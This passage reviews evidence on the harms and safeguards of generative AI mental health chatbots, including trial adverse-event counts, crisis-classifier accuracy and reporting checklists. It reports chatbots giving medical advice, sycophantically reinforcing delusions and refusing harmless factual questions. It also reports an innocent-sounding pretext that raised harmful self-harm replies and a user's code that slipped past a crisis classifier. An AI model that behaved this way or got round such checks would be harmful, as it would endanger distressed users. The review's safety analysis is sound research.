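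The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff had to correct Therabot 13 times, for example because it had given medical advice. The 95% of participants who used the chatbot sent it an average of 260 messages each. If it replied once to each message, it sent about 26,000 replies, and staff corrected about one in 2,000. But if each correction went to a different person, about one user in eight received a reply that staff had to correct, and may have acted on it first. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional, which would make bad medical advice more persuasive.

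Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. This number is hard to interpret because there is no matching count for the waiting list, where people had no chatbot conversations for staff to read. The interventions show that some participants were in serious distress, but not that Therabot caused it.

On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, Therabot users improved by 6.1 points in four weeks, and people on the waiting list improved by 2.6. An improvement of five points counts as clinically meaningful. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know they are getting no treatment.

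### Checking 2,207 generated replies

Woebot Health compared two versions of its own chatbot in October 2023. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81 US adults used a version with an LLM for two weeks, while 79 used one that followed fixed rules. The team looked for adverse events in conversations and questionnaires. After the trial, two staff members checked each of the LLM's 2,207 replies against four rules and found no violations: no medical advice, no diagnosis, no offensive language and no answers to off-topic questions. The team recorded no serious adverse events and no adverse events that it linked to the app.

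The reviewers found four replies they considered undesirable. Three were Spanish replies to one user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. The chatbot assumed that they had been drinking and added that this can mean having a good time and making memories. This would not bother most people, but it would be a bad thing to tell someone who was trying to stop drinking, and the chatbot had not asked whether the user was.

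Campellone and colleagues conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred, but their check cannot establish this because none of its four rules covers whether a reply is true. The LLM also seems to have written only a small part of what people read. Users of the generative version averaged 267 exchanges but only about 27 generated replies (2,207 in total).

Software flagged possibly concerning language, such as an intention to self-harm, from 20 of the 81 people using the generative version and 13 of the 78 using the version with fixed rules. The researchers call the two groups consistent. A gap of this size could easily be chance, but it could also be a real increase that the trial was too small to confirm. The trial did not measure symptoms as an outcome, so the main benefit it found was better listening. Users said the generative version understood their problem 98% of the time,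 compared with 69% for the fixed-rules version.

### What people report when someone asks every week

*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful comparison of adverse events. The company Limbic ran this trial of its app, Limbic Care, with US adults who had raised anxiety or depression scores. For six weeks, 322 people had the app and 209 had a digital workbook that taught the same exercises. Every week, the researchers asked both groups about any new physical or mental health problem, related to the study or not.

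Among the app users, 37.0% reported at least one problem, compared with 38.3% of the workbook users. The problems included infections, injuries, anxiety and family conflicts. None met the standard for a serious adverse event, and only one of the app users' 190 reports was a complaint about the app, which had not relieved someone's stress at work. The similar rate among workbook users suggests that the app users' problems were ones people ordinarily have over six weeks, though 37% might have looked alarming without that comparison.

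The comparison does not rule out some harm. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the share of people with problems in the app group could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher (95% confidence interval). The weekly question also covered both colds and panic attacks, so a small rise in psychological harm could have gone unnoticed.

Users could also rate their conversations. They rated 1,222 and marked one as harmful. A therapist reviewed that conversation and judged the chatbot's behaviour benign, but could not assess how the user had felt on reading the reply. App users spent almost four times as long on the material as workbook users, but showed no greater improvement in anxiety or depression.

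In a smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) studied 147 adults for three weeks, assigning 44 to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, 60 to ordinary ChatGPT and 43 to no treatment. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 improved more in both chatbot groups than in the untreated group, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly. The paper states that the study had no reports of adverse events, which may be because the researchers asked less about them.

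It is hard to believe that none of Kuta and colleagues' 147 participants had a problem. In the Limbic trial, more than a third of the people given only a workbook reported one within six weeks. If each of Kuta and colleagues' participants had just a 10% chance of a comparable problem, the chance of finding none among 147 would be 0.9¹⁴⁷, or about one in five million. The researchers probably recorded only what people volunteered. This is a pity, because the ChatGPT group came closer to ordinary use than any other group in these mental health trials, with only ChatGPT's own safety systems to protect it. The trial also took place before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

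### Two studies of cancer patients

Two of the cancer studies that Jeong and colleagues reviewed tested GPT-4 chatbots with people diagnosed within the past year. In Türkiye, Akdogan and colleagues ran a randomised trial of ChatGPT counselling, the only one of the eight cancer studies with a control group, and measured patients' anxiety and depression. These measures can also help detect harm, because counselling that frightened many patients would raise the group's average anxiety. But if most patients felt calmer, the average would not reveal a few who were frightened, like the woman whom a chatbot's answer kept awake until morning.

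Hasei and colleagues, the only team that had named a psychological risk, ran a pilot study in Japan with children and young adults with cancer. Patients rated their own state before and after using the chatbot, and there was no control group. Scan results and chemotherapy strongly affect a young person's mood in the months after diagnosis, so this design cannot show whether the chatbot made anyone better or worse.

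### The people whom the trials turned away

Researchers have a good reason to exclude people in danger, since it would be hard to justify testing an unproven chatbot on someone planning suicide. Therabot's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*, rules out people with active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues add severe depression to that list. They also found that the researchers who tested Emohaa, a Chinese support chatbot, excluded anyone in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

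The largest trial of 2026 recruited only students with mild to moderate distress, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026). The trial, described in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 995 Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai alerts a human team, on call day and night, when it detects acute distress, according to a news release on EurekAlert!. The paper's abstract does not mention adverse events or the number of alerts, which would be useful evidence about harm.

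People excluded from the trials still use chatbots, as Diel and colleagues' survey of German outpatients showed. Most of the Danish and American patients whose delusions seemed to worsen with chatbot use had illnesses that would have excluded them from the Therabot trial. The trials' results therefore cannot be applied to such patients.

Screening does not remove all the risk, either. The Therabot team had screened for active suicidality, and staff still had to respond to participants' suicidal thoughts. Ms. A might well have passed a sign-up questionnaire, because she had never been psychotic before she came to believe she could talk to her dead brother.

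Participants in the trials also used chatbots far less than the people in the case reports did. Limbic Care's users averaged 61 minutes in six weeks, and Therabot's about six hours over the whole study. Counting messages from both sides, the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed exchanged more than 20,000 each on average, compared with about 520 for Therabot's users. If harm builds up over very long conversations, as several of the experiments suggest, participants in these trials mostly used the chatbots too little for it to appear.

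### How much harm can a trial with no events rule out?

In the Limbic trial, none of the 322 app users reported a serious adverse event over six weeks, but the upper 95% limit on the risk is still 0.93%, or about one user in 107. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the limit at about 3/*n* when none of *n* users has an event. The rule approximates the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 when the risk *p* is small. The limit holds only if the researchers would have heard about every event. Only 267 of the app users completed the final survey, and people in hospital are among the least likely to fill one in. Counting only those 267 raises the limit to 1.1%.

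The harms that worry psychiatrists most may be much rarer than that. In the Danish health records, chatbot use seemed to have worsened delusions in about 2 of every 10,000 patients. Even at ten times that rate, there would be a 52% chance of no cases in a trial with 322 chatbot users.

The table gives the limit for each group of chatbot users, for any kind of harm that nobody in the group had.

| Chatbot | Users | Length | Main exclusions | Upper 95% limit |
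|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 106 | 8 weeks | Active suicidality, bipolar disorder, psychosis, severe depression | 2.8% |
| Woebot | 81 | 2 weeks | Suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent; a suicide attempt in the past year | 3.7% |
| Limbic Care | 322 | 6 weeks | Risk of harming oneself or others; heavy drinking; frequent drug use; current therapy | 0.9% |
| ChatMind | 44 | 3 weeks | Current psychiatric treatment | 6.8% |
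| ChatGPT | 60 | 3 weeks | Current psychiatric treatment | 5.0% |
| Kai | 336 | 12 weeks | More than moderate distress | 0.9% |

Researchers need far more people to show that a chatbot raises the risk of a rare harm than to rule out a common one. Suppose one in 1,000 people without a chatbot has a psychiatric emergency during a trial, and using the chatbot doubles that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. The six groups in the table have 949 people in total.

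The trials also tested old models. Therabot ran on Falcon and Llama 2, Woebot on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and ChatGPT on GPT-4o. Newer models mostly do better in scripted tests, so a current chatbot might well need fewer corrections than Therabot did. But nobody has repeated these trials with newer models.

### Getting worse with a chatbot, and without one

People with depression also get worse when they have no chatbot, so a count of harm among chatbot users means little without a comparison group. This is a fair reply to much of the criticism. National Elf Service reports the average and spread of the changes in PHQ-9 depression scores in the Therabot trial. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 3% of the scores in the Therabot group rose by five points or more in four weeks, which indicates worse symptoms, compared with about 10% on the waiting list. A bell curve would not capture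 a few extreme reactions, though.

It would be better for researchers to count the people who got worse in each group and publish the numbers. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial of self-help for socially anxious students that did not involve a chatbot, reported such a comparison. Three months after the programme, deterioration was 10.9 percentage points less common among students with a self-help book than among those on the waiting list. The confidence interval ran from 21.9 points less common to 0.2 points more common, so the difference could have been due to chance, despite its size. The trial also recorded five fevers in the control group and one among users of the digital programme, but this is not good evidence that self-help prevents fever.

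Removing outliers is a routine statistical step, but it can hide people who got much worse during a trial. McFadyen and colleagues excluded nine people from some analyses because their symptoms had changed unusually much, reasoning that such changes were probably measurement errors. The published average changes also appear to exclude the nine, since they cover 317 app users and 205 workbook users. Some of the nine may have improved dramatically. But anyone who became severely ill during the trial would also be an outlier, and a safety analysis should examine those people first.

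The benefits are less consistent than the Therabot result suggests. Kai's users improved more on anxiety than people in group therapy or on the waiting list, and more on depression than those on the waiting list, but not more on post-traumatic stress. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* appears to analyse the same trial. It reports that 56.5% of the Kai users who started with clinical levels of anxiety no longer had them after 12 weeks, compared with 10.4% in group therapy. But group therapy was a weak comparison, because it did no better than the waiting list on anxiety. Dolan also notes that Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

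Other results are more modest. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, neither an AI nor peer counsellors reduced young adults' anxiety significantly more than no treatment did. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis not limited to generative chatbots, found a small to moderate benefit for depression across ten studies and none for anxiety across eight.

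For people with mild or moderate symptoms and no other help, the trials provide reasonable evidence that a purpose-built chatbot does more good than harm over a few weeks. This does not offset the risk to people with bipolar disorder, who would not have been allowed to enrol. The longer-term effects are also uncertain. Dolan reports that Kai's users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, whereas both groups in the Limbic trial became more likely to try it. Kai's users may simply have felt better and needed less help. But many participants had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up, so the trial cannot show whether some of them went without treatment they came to need.

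## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how well have they been tested?

The purpose-built chatbots in the trials used several safeguards at once, so their low counts of bad replies don't show which safeguards helped. The two with the best support from separate tests are answering from vetted documents, which reduces false statements, and adding a second crisis-response system, which catches most of the crises that the first one misses. But these tests measured chatbots' replies, not whether users came to less harm.

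### One message through the layers

Suppose the woman with cancer writes on Tuesday night that she can't face Friday and no longer sees the point. She may be dreading the appointment or thinking of suicide. In the generative version of Woebot, her message would have gone through several layers of safeguards before she saw a reply.

The first safeguard was a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Campellone and colleagues describe one that flagged messages expressing a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or reporting a recent act of that kind. Woebot kept flagged messages away from the LLM and offered the user a list of helplines. The woman expressed no such intention, so the classifier would probably have let her message through. A second classifier steered users back to the exercise when they wrote something off topic, and it might have done the same with her.

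In the retrieval step, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues, Woebot searched its own library of mental health material for an answer, and the LLM filled the gaps. A library about low mood and anxiety might return an exercise on challenging gloomy predictions, which would be a poor fit for a user whose prediction is realistic.

The LLM's standing instructions included the four rules that staff later used to check its replies. A reply can meet all four rules without including a question about whether the user is thinking of suicide.

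The last layer of safeguards checked the reply. Microsoft's content filter looked for categories such as hate and self-harm, and Woebot's own software checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words. These checks can stop an offensive reply, but they can miss a false survival rate or an omission because neither involves a banned word.

Therabot also screened messages for crisis language, and when it found any, it showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth. But it relied more on people, because staff read the conversations too. They might have noticed the woman's message even if the software did not, though only after Therabot had replied.

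Before the Woebot trial, testers posed as 42 invented users and found no cases of the chatbot breaking its rules. The team found none during the trial either. Because the safeguards were tested together, these results don't show how much each one contributes. Campellone and colleagues suggest removing them one at a time to find out.

### Answering from vetted documents

A chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches its documents for the passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt. It can still give a false reply if the search fetches the wrong passage or if the right passage contains an error that the model repeats.

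*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots for Cancer* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, *JMIR Cancer*, 2025) reports a test using 62 questions in Japanese of the kind the public asks about cancer. The website of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review, covered 31 of them. The other 31 came from Yahoo! Answers posts on topics the website did not cover. The researchers put each question once to versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that used the centre's website, the top ten Google results or no documents.

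The table gives their counts. The last column divides the answers containing a hallucination by the number of answers given.

| Source | Model | Questions answered, of 62 | Answers with a hallucination | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre's website | GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer centre's website | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
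| None | GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% |

The choice of documents affected the odds of a hallucination much more than the choice of model did. After adjustment for other factors, the odds were 16 times as high with no documents as with the centre's website (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 50).

Web search helped mainly where good pages existed. On the 31 questions that the centre's website did not cover, GPT-4 with Google answered 16 and got six of those wrong (38%). With no documents, it got 35% wrong. Many of these questions, such as which mushroom works best against cancer, have no evidence-based answer. GPT-4 named a mushroom both with and without Google.

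The experiment has weaknesses. The abstract describes two independent reviewers, but according to the methods section, one researcher judged the answers and consulted a second when in doubt. Both models are also old. A current model would probably make fewer errors without documents, so adding them may now help less.

### Declining when unsure

The centre's vetted website reduced errors partly because the chatbots that used it often declined to answer. Both chatbots correctly declined all 31 questions that the website did not cover. But GPT-4 also declined nine of the 31 questions that the website did cover, probably because the search failed to find the relevant passage.

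Telling a chatbot to admit ignorance was not enough. The researchers told every chatbot to say so if it did not know an answer, but the two with no documents still answered all 62 questions. TeaBot, a chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, instead classifies the distorted thought in a user's message and abstains if its confidence falls below a set level. The answer-twice check that Kalai and colleagues tried works on the same principle, but it also reduced the number of right answers the models gave.

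When a chatbot declined to answer in the cancer experiment, it suggested somewhere else to ask in only 18 of 116 cases. In the other 98, it told the user little more than that the text did not contain the information. Developers could easily fix this by adding a standard referral.

### Tuning on clinical conversations

Developers can also train a model further on examples of good therapeutic conversation, so it tends to reply in that style. This takes a lot of work if experts write the examples. Therabot took more than 100,000 hours of human labour, according to The Mental Elf. Dartmouth reports that over 90% of replies from earlier versions of Therabot followed best practice. Other teams used far less material. VCounselor's developers had 80 annotated counselling cases, and those of Wellness Buddy, a chatbot for Kenyan students, used public datasets that nobody had adapted for Kenya.

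*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison between a chatbot built for therapy and general-purpose models. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. They sent Ash and six general-purpose models requests about self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. Ash gave potentially harmful content in 6.2% of its replies, compared with 18% to 52% for the others.

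This does not show that tuning made Ash safer, because the general-purpose models ran without any instructions for mental health use, which a developer could have added quickly. Ash's rate of harmful replies also rose from 0.4% to 10% when the researchers added an innocent-sounding reason to the self-harm requests. Specialist training can even coincide with worse results, as with the small medical models that gave caregivers riskier replies than general ones did.

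### Detecting a crisis

A crisis classifier can miss a real crisis or flag a message that doesn't involve one. Its sensitivity is the share of real crises it flags, and its specificity is the share of other messages it doesn't flag. Because crises are rare, most of its alerts can be false even when both measures are high.

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health*, tested a filter made by Verily, the company where most of them work. On 1,800 messages that language models had written for the test, the filter caught 99.0% of crisis messages (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 99.2% of the others (its specificity). At the same accuracy, if a chatbot received 100,000 messages and one in 1,000 was a crisis, the filter would catch about 99 of the 100 crises and wrongly flag about 800 other messages. That crisis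 rate is realistic, since OpenAI estimates that about one ChatGPT message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts.

- Of the 100 crisis messages, the filter flags 100 × 0.990 = 99.
- Of the 99,900 other messages, it wrongly flags 99,900 × 0.008 = 799.
- The false share of all alerts is 799/(799 + 99), or 89%.

So about eight in nine alerts would be false, even with an excellent filter. The next table repeats the calculation for Verily's filter and for OpenAI's free moderation tool, using the sensitivity and specificity that Nelson and colleagues measured on two sets of messages. The second set, from Nvidia, was written by people.

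| Filter | Tested on | Crises caught, of 100 | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Verily's messages | 99 | 799 | 89% |
| Verily | Nvidia's messages | 98 | 14,086 | 99% |
| OpenAI | Verily's messages | 42 | 100 | 70% |
| OpenAI | Nvidia's messages | 88 | 10,090 | 99% |

Verily's own messages were an easy test because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, and the messages without a crisis were about matters such as appointments and insurance. On Nvidia's messages, specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%, which means the share of non-crisis messages wrongly flagged rose almost 18-fold, from 0.8% to 14.1%. OpenAI's tool had fewer false alerts on Verily's messages only because it flagged so few messages, and it missed more than half of the crises.

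A high score on a test set full of crises can be misleading. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports that 98% of a health chatbot's crisis alerts were correct, but 104 of the 178 test messages were crises. If only one in 1,000 messages were a crisis, about 3% of the alerts would be correct with the same error rates. The chatbot also missed 17% of the crises in the test.

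Results from real messages are better than these calculations suggest. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a crisis detector that ran on 102,471 messages from patients of an American telehealth company to their clinicians. The detector, which predates LLM chatbots, combined a list of keywords with a simple statistical model. Only a third of its alerts were false, partly because crises were about five times as common as in the example above. Swaminathan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 97.5%, but they give the number of crises the keyword list missed as 28 in one part of the paper and four in another. If 28 is right, the true sensitivity was nearer 92%.

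### Catching what the classifier misses

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. Ash has a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm, and its chat model is trained to respond to both. They used another LLM to screen every conversation four times, and clinicians checked the conversations that this LLM flagged but the classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In 77 of these, the chat model had still given crisis resources.

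The classifier had flagged 456 of the conversations that the LLM flagged. If all 456 were real cases, it missed 80 out of 536, or 15%. If some were false alarms, it missed a larger share. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and the classifier did not flag the user's later messages written only in that code. Without the second layer, the app would have left many people without a response.

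Stamatis and colleagues put the upper limit on missed cases at 0.5% of all conversations, based on a random sample of 600, of which 594 showed no sign of risk. Ash gave crisis resources in all six conversations that did involve risk, but so small a sample is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among users at risk. The 77 out of 80 result is better evidence, though it covers only cases that the LLM had found.

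The audit also recorded only whether a helpline appeared and did not track whether anyone called it. In one of the three conversations counted as failures, Ash calmed a user without mentioning a helpline, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge to self-harm had passed. In another, the user promised to contact someone. Both replies may have helped more than a phone number would have.

### What human review costs

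False alerts matter less if a trained person checks them before anyone acts on them, and Nelson and colleagues recommend using their filter this way. Swaminathan and colleagues provide the best evidence that this approach can work. Before they introduced their detector, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response. Afterwards, a crisis specialist typically saw an urgent message within 8 to 13 minutes. The study did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

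Therabot's staff read everything for 106 people, which would be impossible for a popular product. Even reading only the alerts takes many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 900 million weekly users, that is 1.35 million people. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, this would take about 2,800 full-time staff, or 28,000 if nine in ten alerts were false. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it is more feasible to have software sort conversations and send only the riskiest to people. That saves money, but reviewers never see the cases the software misses.

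### Telling users what the chatbot cannot do

Many purpose-built chatbots begin by explaining their limits. Woebot told users that it was neither a human nor a therapist. In another study in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, the researchers held a 30-minute video call with each participant first. The developers of MindTalker, a chatbot for people with dementia, advised users to go through the introduction with a relative.

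The review gives no evidence on whether these measures changed what users later believed or did. The closest test is a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which warning a user about sycophancy reduced the risk of a false belief but did not remove it. People also read an introduction when they sign up, which may be months before they most need it.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest warning people during use instead, and prompting them to take a break or sleep when their use becomes intense. They did not test these measures. Such messages would at least reach people at the right time, and sleep loss preceded the illness in both of the best-documented cases of delusions.

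### What the makers of general-purpose chatbots changed

Most people in distress use general-purpose chatbots, so changes to those could affect far more people. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, it said the model gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. OpenAI also described a new training method called safe completions, which teaches the model to give a partial or general answer instead of refusing or supplying dangerous detail. It acknowledged that its safeguards needed to be stronger in long conversations.

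In October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI released a larger update that trained GPT-5 to recognise signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance on the chatbot. ChatGPT also began moving sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI published two kinds of result on deliberately difficult conversations.

| Topic | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard: August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 |
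|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are more trustworthy, although any two clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of replies. For the other figures, OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and used software to grade the result. The 27% figure is still informative because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own earlier model. It also fits the result of Shen and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT on psychotic messages in late August 2025 and saw no improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

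In 2026, OpenAI added two features that work beyond a single reply. One lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to alert if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when software detects such a risk, it tells the user that the contact may be notified. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short message without any details of the chat. OpenAI gives no figures for missed cases or false alarms. The feature protects only people who have someone to name and set it up in advance.

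The second feature keeps brief notes of earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and violence, but not delusions. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in cases of suicide and self-harm rose by 39% across separate conversations, and by 50% in long single ones after related training. These figures are hard to judge without the starting rates, because a 50% rise could take a model from 20% safe replies to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

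In December 2025, Anthropic described a classifier that looks for suicidal content in conversations with Claude and triggers a banner with local helplines, drawn from a network covering more than 170 countries. The banner should prevent the wrong phone numbers that Pichowicz and colleagues often saw chatbots give. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of clearly risky single messages and in 86% of longer conversations, compared with 97.2% and 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Nearly all of the improvement was in longer conversations, so testing only single messages would have missed it.

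Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, points out that chatbots differ in how they detect and respond to risk, and that their methods are often opaque. It calls for shared guidance, starting with suicide and self-harm.

### What outside tests show

Outside tests support much of what OpenAI and Anthropic say about delusions. In December 2025, Nicholls and colleagues gave Lee's transcript to five models, and GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 were by far the safest. When Moore and colleagues replayed conversations, GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies about a third as often as GPT-4o.

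The results on requests for harmful information are worse. Stamatis and colleagues judged 12% of GPT-5's replies about self-harm potentially harmful, compared with 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's. For replies about eating disorders, the figures were 18%, 58% and 54%. The researchers mostly work for a competitor of OpenAI, and they tested the models through a programming interface, without ChatGPT's own protections. These results need not conflict with those on delusions, because a model can get better at recognising that a user is ill while getting worse at withholding harmful information from someone who shows no sign of illness.

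Claude's crisis response also performed well in a test by Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates technology for families. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered help and kept doing so when they pushed back or changed the subject. However, it also made false claims confidently and without warning, which a crisis banner does not prevent. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support because it does not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere.

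### When a safer reply helps less

Some safeguards reduce one risk by making the chatbot less useful. In one test, researchers asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five risk levels. According to HealthDay, none answered the most dangerous questions directly, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, but the chatbots did not distinguish well among the middle levels. When Stamatis and colleagues repeated the method, Ash never directly answered a question in the two riskiest groups, but it also directly answered only 5% of the safest questions, compared with 100% for the GPT-5 models. A bereaved parent with an ordinary factual question might get nothing useful from Ash and go to a chatbot with weaker protection.

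Friendliness can also conflict with honesty. Anthropic gave its models older conversations that might already have become sycophantic and checked whether they changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic attributes the difference to having trained Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and Opus to push back less. A person with a delusion may need the pushback, but may also stop talking to a chatbot that keeps contradicting them.

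An accurate reply can still distress a patient. Nishisako and colleagues checked answers for false or harmful statements but did not assess how a frightened patient would take them. Even with a perfect set of documents, a chatbot could give a woman with cancer a correct survival figure that she did not want. It would need other instructions to ask first whether she wanted to know it, and to check whether she had written about not seeing the point.

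## What should a study report about harm, and who requires it?

Safeguards are hard to compare when each research team records different problems, or none. Researchers have written three checklists to make such studies more consistent: CHART, for tests of chatbots' health advice; TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that develop or evaluate language models; and CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials of AI. All three have an item on faulty output, but none requires a hallucination rate or a count of missed crises. Only CONSORT-AI requires researchers to report harm to participants.

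### What the checklists cover

The CHART guideline, *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025), applies to studies in which researchers put questions to a chatbot and judge its answers. It has 12 items with 39 subitems, set out after 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others voted on what to include. Under subitem 10c, researchers should report how they evaluated "potentially harmful, biased, or misleading responses".

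A longer article explaining the checklist, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies*, defines a harmful response as advice that could cause physical, emotional or psychological harm to someone who received it. It suggests that researchers report the percentage of harmful responses and grade the possible harm on a scale such as the World Health Organization's, which has five degrees from none to death. Researchers may also choose another method. A hallucination would usually count as a misleading response, but a team that never tested the chatbot with a message from someone in crisis would have no missed crises to report.

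CHART also has a shorter checklist for abstracts, which leaves out subitem 10c, so a paper can follow both checklists without mentioning harmful replies in its abstract, the part that most people read. The main checklist does not cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time, so for now its safety item mostly applies to tests in which no patient sees the replies. The CHART Collaborative plans extensions for these trials and follow-up studies. Until then, it encourages authors to combine CHART with the usual guideline for their type of study.

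Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, cover a wider range of work, from training a new model to testing one in a hospital. They warn that automated scores may not detect hallucinations or omissions. Yet their checklist has no item on adverse events, and its item on errors applies to only five kinds of task, such as giving long answers to questions or summarising records. Conversational agents are in a separate category outside those five. Because the categories can overlap, researchers could class a chatbot as a question-answering system and report its errors, or decide that the item does not apply. Other items would still help readers judge safety, including those on the model's version, the prompts and the qualifications of the people who rated the replies.

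*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to the standard CONSORT checklist for randomised trials. The standard item on harm covers all important harms or unintended effects in each group, so it includes psychological harm if the researchers consider it important. One of the added items requires researchers to describe any analysis of performance errors (failures of the AI to perform as expected) or explain why they did none. Researchers decide what counts as an error, so one team could count every false statement and another only the replies that gave a diagnosis, and both would satisfy the item.

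| | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | Evaluation of harmful, biased or misleading replies | Presence and type of errors, for some tasks | Any analysis of performance errors, or the reason for having none |
| Harm to participants | No item | No item | All important harms in each group |
| Psychological harm | Named only in the explanatory article | Not named | Not named |
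| Hallucination rate | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Missed crises | Not required | Not required | Not required |

These checklists are advice unless a journal or funder enforces them, and researchers often don't follow them. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, compared 74 reports of medical trials, published up to April 2026, with CONSORT-AI. Only nine reports cited it. Twenty-seven (36%) fully met the item on performance errors, and 17 (23%) the item on the model's version. The scoring was strict, since a report had to answer every question the reviewers had drawn from an item. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI did not do detectably better on either item, but they are too few to reveal a modest difference.

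Ko and colleagues argue that wider use of CONSORT-AI would not be enough, because it was written with older kinds of AI in mind. For example, one item covers how researchers handled poor-quality input. A hospital can reject a blurred scan before an AI system reads it, but a chatbot has to handle a caregiver's confused message. None of the 72 reports to which this item applied met it in full. CONSORT-AI also has no item on the system prompt, and only 20 of the 74 reports included the prompt.

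Only 6 of the 38 reports on systems for patients and the public explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions, compared with all 23 on systems for clinicians. This gap matters more for tracing harm, because nobody can tell whether a false reply changed anything if the trial didn't record what people did after reading it.

### Is a false reply an adverse event?

An adverse event is something that happens to a person's health, so a false reply is not one by itself. But a false reply can lead to an adverse event even if the person never acts on it. The woman with cancer might read an invented survival rate, do nothing about it and still lie awake for three nights. Her insomnia would be the adverse event, and the false reply would be a possible cause. If she had closed the app before the reply appeared, the chatbot would still have produced a false reply, but there would have been no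 adverse event.

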